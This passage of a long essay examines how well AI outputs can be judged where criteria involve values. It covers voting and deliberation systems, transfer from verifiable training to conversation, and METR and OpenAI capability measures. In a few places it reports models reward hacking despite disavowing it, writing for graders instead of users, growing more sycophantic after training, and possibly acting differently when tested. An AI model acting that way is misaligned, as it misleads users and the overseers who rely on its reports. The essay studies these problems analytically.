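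Later researchers replaced the simulated workers with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 100 model-driven workers. Each has an income based on US census data and is given a written personality, such as an entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. In one version, workers lose a fixed amount of utility whenever the model playing them reports dissatisfaction with their taxes, so the score depends partly on a language model's estimate of how an entrepreneur or a teacher would feel.

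The language-model planner's tax schedule scored 93% higher than the US federal rates in the paper's experiments, while a tuned Saez schedule scored 114% higher. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the planner as an improvement on Saez. The Saez tuning started from the planner's schedule, so the planner contributed to the higher score. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that its language-model planner beat Saez in a different simulation. None of these results shows how real taxpayers would respond.

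### A sharing rule chosen by vote

Researchers can put sharing rules to a vote of the people affected instead of writing a formula for fairness. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) did this with a four-player game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players decide how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule then divides the fund among them.

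Suppose the richest player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and the other three each contribute both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. The researchers tested three traditional ways of dividing it:

| Rule | Basis of each share | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
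| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. Equal shares reward players who contribute nothing, and contributions under this rule fell over time. The libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player in this example gives up 5 coins and gets 2.5 back, so has little reason to contribute. Rich players contributed less under that rule when the others were poorer, which left less for everyone.

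Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then used reinforcement learning to find a rule that would win these virtual players' votes. New groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a traditional one, then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for money. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. It also won 63.3% against human referees who had about an hour's training and earned £2 for every vote they received.

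The AI's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. The sum, the product and the minimum can't express this condition because they depend only on final incomes, not contributions. People's votes revealed a preference that such a formula would have left out.

The researchers also trained a rule on simulated players who maximized their own returns. That rule paid out mostly to the three poorer players, the richest one soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less. Of the people who tried both, 57.2% preferred the rule based on human behaviour. This is a reason for caution about the AI Economist, because its workers are also rational maximizers.

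Voting has its own biases. The players knew whether they were rich or poor, unlike people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, and in unequal games three poorer players could always outvote one rich player. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the risk of a "tyranny of the majority" but consider it less acute for income, because the disadvantaged are usually the majority. When inequality was greatest, the AI's rule won only 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not a reliable difference.

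Karten and colleagues found that settling the criterion democratically can lead to majority tyranny. In their simulation, three workers elected one of themselves to set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

Koster's participants were paid online workers in the UK and US, and their choices affected nobody outside their group of four. Later work studies resources that can run out. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) trained a neural network to distribute a common pool that lasts only if recipients give something back. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks and examines how equal and proportional shares affect cooperation, sustainability and inequality. A rule may do well on one of these measures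 and badly on another, so someone still has to decide how much each matters.

### The Habermas Machine

A vote records which option people prefer but doesn't help them find a better one. In *deliberation*, people exchange reasons and may change their minds before deciding. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system to assist with deliberation, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

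Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. A language model drafted many group statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings in a simulated election. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and criticized the winner, and the system repeated the process using their criticisms.

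Participants preferred the AI's statements 56% of the time over those of human mediators, who had some training and a financial incentive but were not professionals. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to summarize the opinions fairly or include the minority's view. After deliberation, the margin between the two sides within a group grew by about eight percentage points, while only reading one another's opinions had no such effect.

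The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. Minorities made up 29% of participants where a group disagreed, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The criterion is endorsement, and a group can endorse something false. The system does not check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that it is meant for participants who are already informed. Endorsement can also be over-optimized, as with chatbots that flatter their users. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that maximizing endorsement in very large groups could produce short, bland statements with little content. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics who consider endorsement insufficient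 and argues that participants must be able to trace and contest how the system represents them. One of those critics, Volpe, observes that Habermas never treated consensus as the goal of deliberation.

Other recent projects try to make deliberation less work. People using the Habermas Machine still have to read, write and come back for the next round, so *Habermolt* (2026) gives each person an AI representative to deliberate on their behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) tests processes in which AI agents interview people and write a policy. The experiment, which 814 Americans completed, compares these processes to one in which people join the discussion directly. Delegation saves time, but an agent may misunderstand the person it represents.

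### Arrow's theorem

A group that deliberates may still disagree and have to combine its members' rankings. Suppose three voters each support one of the formulas for Maria and Tom's incomes:

- The supporter of the sum ranks the policies A, B, C.
- The supporter of the product ranks them B, C, A.
- The supporter of the minimum ranks them C, B, A.

B beats each of the others by two votes to one, so a majority vote gives a clear answer. If a new voter who ranks the policies C, A, B replaces the supporter of the minimum, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. When the chair holds a vote between two policies and then puts the winner against the third, the policy left out of the first vote always wins, so the chair can decide the result by choosing the order.

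In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no clever method of combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. With at least two voters and three options, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever rankings the voters submit.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each voter orders X and Y, and not on opinions about some other option Z.
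- No single voter's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting meets all four of Arrow's conditions when there are only two options, as in each of Koster's contests. With more options, a designer has to give up at least one condition, and that choice can change which option wins. The Habermas Machine's voting method does not meet the condition about other options, so adding or removing a draft can change the order of two others, but it does prevent near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

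Social welfare functions avoid the theorem because they use more than rankings. The table of incomes shows that Maria gains 20,000 dollars when policy B replaces A, while her ranking shows only that she prefers B. But the numbers must be comparable between people, which is easy for incomes and much harder for well-being or strength of opinion. Tessler's team had earlier tried utilitarian and Rawlsian formulas for combining opinions. According to the 2026 paper, the drawback is that these formulas assume one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's, and participants can gain influence by exaggerating.

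A designer can also protect minorities through the voting method. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a rule for systems like the Habermas Machine under which a group's power to block statements grows with its size. A statement can't win if 30% of participants all prefer the same 70% of the possible statements to it. The rule guarantees this protection, whereas Tessler's team measured a favourable average. But someone still had to decide that minorities should have this much power, and a group that blocks a statement may be defending an unfair privilege.

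### People nobody asked

An expert who writes a social welfare function can give weight to people who cannot vote, such as children, foreigners and people not yet born. But the expert has to guess what they need, and the people in the formula have no say in their weights. In the AI Economist, for example, the simulated builders did not choose the scoring formula, which ignores the top income.

Votes and deliberation let only those who take part speak for themselves. In a virtual citizens' assembly, the share of participants who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51% after they used the Habermas Machine. The 200 participants were representative of the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. People abroad who hoped to claim asylum in the UK could not take part, though the question affected them most.

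Some people with a right to take part will also stay away. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The 2026 paper by Tessler's team notes that language models may also be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English. A simulated election that counts every predicted ranking equally will still be unfair if it predicts some people's rankings less accurately than others'.

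### Open formulas and unstated judgements

Defenders of formulas can reply that every tax policy weighs some people against others, whether or not anyone writes the weights down. A minister who calls a tax "fair" has made the same sort of choice as Zheng and colleagues, but nobody can tell from that word how much the top earner's income counts. Because the researchers published their formula, readers can find the zero weight on that income, object to it, and calculate what a different weight would do, which they can't do with a physician's overall impression or a user's thumbs-up.

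People can contest a published formula only if they understand it and have some power to change it. An exact score may also discourage objections by making a moral choice look like a technical result. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could use a future version of their system to increase inequality and then use the AI's answer to avoid responsibility.

The allocation of donated kidneys in the United States is an example of a successful challenge. In the early 2000s, according to Tessler and colleagues (2026), the system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics objected that counting extra years was unfair to older patients, and that the system neglected how urgently some people needed a kidney. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, patients and experts produced a new formula with ten variables,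 which doctors and patient groups widely praised.

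## Whether skill trained on checkable tasks reaches tasks of judgement

Labs cannot build a checker for fair kidney allocation, or for good advice to a man who has quarrelled with his brother. They can train a model on mathematics and code, where checkers exist, and hope that it gets better at everything else too. Karpathy called this kind of hope generalization with "fingers crossed". Researchers have started to measure how well it works.

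### Separating the prompts from the reward

RLVR models are mostly trained on mathematics and RLHF models on conversation, so if one is better at conversation, the reason could be either the prompts or the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward*.

They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about four billion parameters that had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant. Every run used the same learning algorithm and went through 5,000 prompts 15 times, which took about three hours on eight graphics processors. The prompts came from three pools:

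- Math: competition problems, such as the probability that a random arrangement of the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives an odd number
- Web: questions from many fields, mostly science and engineering, with an answer on file
- Chat: open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong

Each run used either a verifier or a reward model. The verifier rewarded only a correct final answer, which for the web questions meant that a small model compared the answer with a reference answer. The reward model scored the whole reply without access to the reference answer. Chat prompts have no reference answer, so no run could combine them with a verifier.

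The table gives the main results in percent. MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard test conversation. In these two, a language model compares each reply with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score is roughly how often the new reply wins.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
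| No training | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half math, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

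Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, although that training did not reward good conversation. Training on chat prompts with a reward model raised it to 61.2 and improved mathematics almost as much as the verifier did, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The two methods differed by three problems out of 500 on MATH500, and training with the verifier scored slightly higher on AIME, which has the hardest problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness.

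Changing only the reward, by using the reward model, added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with the math prompts but 12.7 with the web prompts. This makes sense if there is little reason to prefer one correct solution to a competition problem over another, while correct answers to an economics question can differ a lot in usefulness.

More training on checkable tasks did not close the gap. Other researchers trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same base model, using a verifier and 46 times as many web prompts, and it scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Models trained on chat prompts with the reward model scored 34.8 with 1,000 prompts, 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, though the runs with more prompts also had more training steps.

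Training on checkable tasks could even make a model worse at conversation. When Yin and colleagues gave the chat-trained model a second round of training on math with the verifier, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Training on math first and chat second produced their best MATH500 score with this model, 83.2, but an AlpacaEval score of only 48.8.

### What carried over

Learning to answer the question and then stop can explain much of the model's jump from 4.3 to 29.9. The base model was bad at answering anything. On Arena-Hard, about a quarter of its replies ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with only 3.2% after the math training. Fixing that will win a model more comparisons on any subject, so the jump is weaker evidence than it looks that solving equations makes a model better at talking to people.

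Yin and colleagues also ran the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Training on math with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while training on chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 35.1. The gain from math training was therefore 17% of the gain from chat training, compared with 45% for the Qwen model. On Arena-Hard, the shares were 6% for Llama and 71% for Qwen. The Llama model also gained only about three points on MATH500, so it had less new skill to transfer. Still, its result is probably the better guide to the models that labs sell, since all of them can already answer a prompt and stop.

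The mathematics scores show a similar mixture. On the 90 AIME problems, math training almost doubled the success rate on a single attempt, from 7.7% to 14.3%. With 32 attempts per problem, though, the base model solved 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 35. The training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

The conversation scores depend heavily on the judge, the open model Qwen2-72B-Instruct. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the same replies, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score was 21.9 instead of 61.2, and the math-trained model's was 8.9 instead of 29.9. Neither the change of judge nor an adjustment for length and formatting altered the order of the models. However, Gemini regraded only three of the trained models and not the base model, so the estimated size of the gain from math training depends on Qwen's scores alone.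 No humans rated the replies. A reward model and a judge may well favour the same qualities that people don't value, in which case training on the reward model would raise the judge's scores.

Small models are useful here because researchers can train one many times, changing one thing each time. The main results held up with an eight-billion-parameter model and with smaller reward models. But the experiment covered only single replies by models that did not reason at length first, while today's leading models work for hours as agents. It also provides little evidence about value-laden criteria. Better advice about hotels in Hong Kong is evidence that a model is more helpful, but not that it can weigh a mother's independence against her safety.

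### METR's time horizons and tests of judgement

METR has tried to compare checkable and less checkable work on the leading models themselves. Its best-known measure is the *time horizon*. People and models attempt the same tasks, and METR uses the time people need as the measure of difficulty. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

P(success on a task of length t) = σ(b × log₂(h/t))

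where σ is the same function as in the reward model formula. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. The number b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, or eightfold growth in a year. On November 20, 2026, METR updated the plot with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

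The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor too, and the doubling time doesn't change. The trend would be biased, however, if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, because those tasks would look shorter than they should.

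A steady trend on these tasks doesn't show how well models do work that nobody can score automatically. The original tasks also differed from ordinary work in other ways. Witkin, quoting METR, points out that none involved other agents, and few had penalties for mistakes or required the model to use a limited resource sparingly.

METR therefore also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they are well placed to judge the work, but they are also judging candidates for part of their own job. According to Newsroom America, they considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true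 only if a design can be above the bar without being useful. The improvement over the year is therefore more reliable than the exact number of useful designs.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This shows that a model can be excellent at proofs and still be a mediocre judge of other kinds of argument that no kernel can check. The result also bears on the argument for optimism, because Beren and Leike both expect judging to be easier than producing, and the models can produce philosophical arguments. It doesn't refute them, since judging may be easier than producing for both people and models even if people are better judges.

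Neither result includes a doubling time. Moving from clearly below a bar to just above it is progress, but nobody can say whether it amounts to one doubling or five. METR's update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Matt Putz, one of its contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

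### Tasks set by OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents, working without help, complete tasks that the company's researchers actually wanted done. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

These agents do worse than METR's original plot suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculates that AI can handle internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Naam adds that the gap is widening, because the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly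 from June to October than projected.

How wide the gap looks depends on the success rate one chooses. METR's curve has two unknowns, h and b, and OpenAI published two success rates for each month, which is just enough to solve for both. Treating the tasks as three and six hours long gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
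| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve well below two hours, but the October figure is close to Naam's.

This follows from the fall in b from 0.69 to 0.46. The agents got much better at long tasks, while some of the shorter ones presumably kept failing for reasons other than length. A misunderstood request or a broken tool would cause such failures, though only misunderstanding the request is a failure of judgement.

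Part of the gap also comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist who knows the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such specialists, that could account for a factor of 10 in the 33-fold gap. The remaining factor of 3.3 is about seven months of progress at METR's original rate. Naam thinks the gap is too large to explain this way, and if it widened, that would support Naam's view.

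In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, agents' success rates don't closely follow how easily the work can be checked. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Code is the easiest of these to test, yet it had the lowest success rate. Task length and difficulty probably differ between the categories, so this is weak evidence about checkability in either direction. It is still a reason not to equate "real work" with work that lacks a checker.

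### Anthropic and Toby Ord on a lower plateau

In June 2026, Anthropic described the abilities it tracks as rising together. The philosopher Toby Ord expects ability to level off lower on tasks where nothing can be checked. The disagreement matters for the argument for optimism because a model whose judgement stops improving will become less and less suited to evaluating the artifacts it is given.

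The two views predict nearly the same thing at first. Suppose a model's skill at checkable tasks is v. On the first view, its skill at judgement might also be v. On the second, it might be 60 × (1 − e^(−v/60)), which never exceeds 60. These formulas are invented, but any plateau behaves in a similar way:

| Checkable skill | Judgement, rising together | Judgement, with a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
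| 30 | 30 | 24 |
| 120 | 120 | 52 |

Distinguishing 10 from 9 would require a precise measure of judgement, but physicians applying the same rubric criterion to the same reply disagree more than a fifth of the time.

Companies track the abilities they can score, and Naam argues that the need for mechanical scoring has tilted AI benchmarks toward clear-cut tasks. If most of the tracked abilities can be checked mechanically, they could all improve together while judgement falls behind unnoticed. Combining them into one index, as Anthropic does internally, would make that gap even harder to see.

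Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that it may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that poses unusual machine learning problems. The results are scored automatically, so a lack of automatic checking can't be the reason. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on the benchmark's setup, in which models have no outside tools, though it also had little earlier data for comparison. Even among checkable tasks, progress may therefore depend on which ones labs train models to do.

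Yin and colleagues' results give Ord some support, because 46 times as much practice on checkable tasks left the conversation score near 30. But the web-trained model's score was still climbing when training ended, from 27.6 after five passes to 31.2 after ten and 35.1 after fifteen. Labs can also train with a reward model and chat prompts instead of verifiers. The score then rose far higher and showed no sign of levelling off, so a limit on what checkable tasks can teach need not limit what the model can learn.

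However, a reward model can introduce its own limit. Gao and colleagues found that a reward model's scores kept rising after true quality had begun to fall, and in open-ended work nobody may notice when this happens. Ord could therefore be right about the plateau even if every published score for conversation keeps rising.

The evidence from 2026 shows that models' judgement and messy work are improving but lag behind their mathematics and code. METR's staff rate newer models' evaluation designs higher than last year's, and OpenAI's agents complete more of the tasks its researchers set. In a plateau, the time horizon would keep doubling for several years while METR's researchers still called the best designs borderline.

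### Judging well and acting on the judgement

Even if Anthropic is right and models become as good at judging advice as at checking algebra, they might still give bad advice. A model with the ability to give good verdicts when asked may not have the disposition to act on them when nobody asks. Barnett made the same distinction in his 2023 argument about GPT-4.

An experimenter could measure separately whether a model recognises good advice and whether it gives it. The experimenter would write a frank reply and a flattering reply to each of 100 requests for advice, then ask the model which reply is better for the user. Next, they would send the model each request in a fresh conversation and record which kind of reply it writes. If the model picked the frank reply 90 times as a judge but wrote one only 50 times as an adviser, then in at least 40 cases it flattered a user although it could tell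 that frankness was better. Raising its score as a judge from 90 to 95 would not help those users.

Programming shows more clearly that a model can have the relevant judgement and not use it. In METR's study, models disavowed reward hacking but did it anyway.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be a more recent example. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. In his account, it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he also reports that most feedback on the model was negative, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said at its release that there was more work to do on making the models "nice to work with". The model also cheated less than any other in Gray Swan's tests.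 That is compatible with Zvi's impression, because a model can stay within every boundary and still write for the grader instead of the user.

Outside observers can't easily tell whether Astra misunderstands its users or understands them correctly but pursues a different goal. Better training in judgement would help with misunderstanding, but correcting the goal requires changing what the model's training rewards.

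Most of the tests above measure both ability and disposition. When a model's evaluation design doesn't meet METR's standard, the model may have been unable to do better, or it may have optimized for the appearance of a good design. An agent that fails a task at OpenAI may have misunderstood the researcher or taken a shortcut it could tell was unwelcome. A model with a low score may therefore still have the ability, and the disposition behind a high score may not hold elsewhere if the model detected that it was being tested.

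Training with a checker can also spread an unwanted disposition. A model rewarded millions of times for satisfying a grader may learn mathematics, but it may also learn to look for the grader. The version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on bad tasks did learn this, and OLMo 3 agreed with users more often after its RLVR training stage. Yin and colleagues measured how far the useful skill spreads from checkable tasks to conversation. They did not test whether their math-trained models had also become more sycophantic, and the conversation scores could not have shown this, because a judge that favors flattery would score it as an improvement.

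## What the cases share and how far the optimism carries over

Skill trained on checkable tasks carries over only partly to work that needs judgement. Somebody still has to judge an AI system's output in value-laden cases, and the seven cases below differ in how well anyone can judge it.

| Case | Who sets the criterion | What gives the verdict | Time to a verdict | Can people reproduce errors? | Can the artifact influence its judge? | Do informed people dispute the standard? |
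|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | Author of the formal statement | Kernel | Seconds to hours | Yes | No, apart from software bugs | Rarely |
| Programs | Authors of the tests, maintainers | Tests or code review | Seconds to days | Usually | Sometimes, by tampering with tests | Sometimes, over quality |
| AlphaEvolve's searches | Researchers | Scoring code | Seconds or minutes | Yes | No, but it can exploit loose scoring | Rarely |
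| Health advice | Physicians, trial designers | Rubric, physicians or patients' health | Seconds for a rubric, weeks to years for health | In the text, but not in the patient | Yes, unless the outcome is a fact such as death | Yes, over risks and trade-offs |
| Advice rated by users | Developers | Ratings and reward models | Seconds | Rarely | Yes | Often |
| Companion chatbots | Researchers, developers | Questionnaires | Weeks to years | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
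| Tax and sharing rules | Economists or voters | Formula or vote | Instant for a formula, years for real effects | In a simulation | Voters yes, a formula no | Yes |

How quickly or exactly an output can be judged does not separate the easy cases from the hard ones. A user can rate a reply about as fast as a computer can run a small test, and a welfare formula scores a tax policy as exactly as Lean checks a proof.

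Every case also has a gap between what the specification says and what it was meant to capture. The kernel will accept a proof of the trivial version of the extreme value theorem, a check for ordered output will pass a program that returns nothing, and the product of equality and productivity does not depend on the richest person's income.

The cases differ more in how people discover the gap. A one-line proof of a famous theorem looks suspicious, and anyone can rerun a faulty program. But a man whose chatbot wrongly told him he was right about his brother can't relive the year with franker advice. The chatbot may also have persuaded him that things turned out well, and if he complains, his friends may disagree about whether the advice was bad. These difficulties correspond to the last three columns of the table and tend to occur together. Health advice is a partial exception. Survival takes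 a long time to measure, but a persuasive reply can't change how many people survive, and nobody doubts that survival matters.

### Familiar standards for unfamiliar things

The argument for optimism starts from the claim that people can judge new artifacts by a familiar criterion. This is true in most of the cases. For example, even a tax schedule that nobody can explain leaves each person with a definite income.

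Companion chatbots are the clearest exception. People developed their standard of friendship among other people, where enjoyable company usually came with mutual obligation. They never had to apply it to two years of evening conversations with software. The novelty of these chatbots makes the criterion itself uncertain, as Carlsmith describes for concepts that people extend to strange cases.

### Guarantees and track records

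The next step in the argument is that an evaluator who is competent with a criterion judges new artifacts reliably. This is true of a sound checker, whose guarantee covers every artifact, including those unlike any earlier ones. A person or a trained model has only a track record, such as correct verdicts on 99% of the cases in some population. This average gives no assurance about artifacts that never occur in that population.

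If no artifact is more than k times as common in a new population as it was in the old one, the evaluator's error rate can be at most k times as high. An error rate of 1% could then rise to at most 2% if k = 2, but it could reach 100% if k = 100, in which case the track record provides no guarantee.

Best-of-n sampling can make a type of reply up to n times as common. Suppose 1% of a model's replies are bad and the judge mistakenly gives exactly those the highest scores. The judge is right about 99% of the replies the model ordinarily produces. But if developers choose the highest-scoring of 100 replies, they get a bad one whenever the batch contains any, which happens 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

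This is the worst case, but moderate optimization did improve quality in Gao and colleagues' experiments. An evaluator could also refuse to judge anything that looks unfamiliar. That helps only if bad artifacts look strange, but the misleading answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment looked well supported.

### Late, irreversible and disputed outcomes

Even a reliable verdict must arrive in time to block a bad artifact or change how the model behaves. If a system advises 1,000 new patients a day and its mistakes take ten months to show up in death rates, about 300,000 people will have received its advice by then. Labs also replace models faster than researchers can study them. For example, the Oxford study of medical advice, published in February 2026, tested models from 2024.

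Some outcomes can't be undone by the time the verdict is known. For example, a late verdict on the care plan may help other families but not the mother.

Disputed standards cause a different problem in training. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt reply to a question and 40% prefer a gentle one, and each group is right about what suits it. Under the usual formula for reward models, the blunt reply scores about 0.4 points higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. A model that only maximizes the score will give the blunt reply every time.

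The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model softens this less than one might expect. If β is the weight on the penalty, ideal training multiplies the starting odds of the blunt reply by

e^(0.405/β)

If β = 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either reply, the trained model gives the blunt reply 98% of the time, even though only a modest majority of raters preferred it. Developers could instead train the model to work out which kind of reply each user needs, but then they would have to judge whether it had done so correctly.

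### Barnett's argument about human values

The best evidence for optimism about value-laden criteria is that language models already judge ordinary moral cases well. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* directs this point at researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who have long considered alignment very hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI once imagined asking a genie to get somebody's mother away from the centre of a building. The wish doesn't specify that she should arrive alive and unburned, or countless other conditions a person would take for granted. GPT-4's answers generally take these unstated conditions into account.

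Barnett separates two problems. Developers need a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person could, and they need an AI that pursues the outcomes the function rates highly. He thinks MIRI expected both problems to be hard and that the first has turned out to be easier. GPT-4 gives its judgements openly when asked, so people can inspect and use them. They could not do that with a model that understood human values but lied or stayed silent.

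In Barnett's account, MIRI's researchers reply that they never doubted an advanced AI would understand human values, and that the hard part was always getting it to care. There is good reason to expect a difference between the two, because training a model to predict prices tends to correct its false beliefs about inflation, which make its predictions worse, but a model that is indifferent to human welfare can still predict prices well. Developers can reward kindness as directly as they reward accuracy, but only in behaviour they can see and judge.

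In a separate post, *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says the model's ethics could conceivably be fake, but he finds it more plausible that alignment generalizes well, as one might expect in a person.

A model can be a useful judge of another model's work without caring about people, if its verdicts are accurate. The more immediate difficulty is how accurate they need to be. Barnett's standard is an average person, and he considers it unreasonable to demand much more. That standard is sensible for a judge who answers occasional questions, but much less safe for a function that another system will search for weaknesses, as the best-of-100 example shows. An average person's opinion also can't establish whether a chatbot is good for Daniel, the contented user who dropped his friends, because what people say when asked may differ from what they would endorse after long reflection.

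A model's judgment also depends on how the question is put to it. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, models often sided with users whom human readers had judged to be at fault. A developer who wants Barnett's function should therefore test it on complaints written by the person at fault, as well as on neutral descriptions of what happened.

### Easier judging, plain harms and small trials

Beren and Leike are right that judging is often easier than producing, but this is truer of finding faults than of ruling them out. If a reviewer says that a reply recommends ten times the right dose, anyone can look up the dose, but confirming that the reply has no serious faults may take as long as writing a new one. AI assistants that point out mistakes, as Leike proposed, are therefore very useful when they find some, but how far we can trust a reply in which they find none depends largely on how thorough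 they are.

The optimists have a strong point that many harms are plain to everyone. A reader can usually recognize a chatbot's encouragement of self-harm, for example, from the text alone. But people can agree that an outcome is harmful without knowing what caused it. Everyone agreed that the deaths in the heart-drug trial were bad, yet a doctor looking at any one of them could have blamed the patient's heart disease. Only the comparison with placebo showed that the drugs were killing people.

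Developers can also start with small, reversible trials. If a trial of n people finds no serious harm, the true rate is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. A clean trial of 300 people suggests a rate below 1%. A trial that size would miss a harm that affects one person in 10,000 97% of the time, and the harm would then affect 50,000 people in a service with 500 million users. Releasing to gradually larger groups would reveal the harm sooner, if developers measure the right thing. OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o was small and reversible, but it measured users' approval rather than harm.

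Some effects appear only when nearly everyone uses a system. A student who prefers a companion chatbot can go back to her classmates, but that may be harder if they all have one too. But people can make many decisions more reversible than they first seem. For example, the mother could spend a month in a care home before anyone sells her house.

The conclusion of the argument is that novelty in a model's outputs is not in itself a dangerous distribution shift. This is true for proofs, apart from software bugs, and for programs to the extent that the tests cover what users need. It is reasonable for new health advice that relies on facts established by trials. For personal advice and companionship, a new output may well be harmless, but there is little evidence that the evaluator would notice if it weren't.

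### Mechanical checks on part of an artifact

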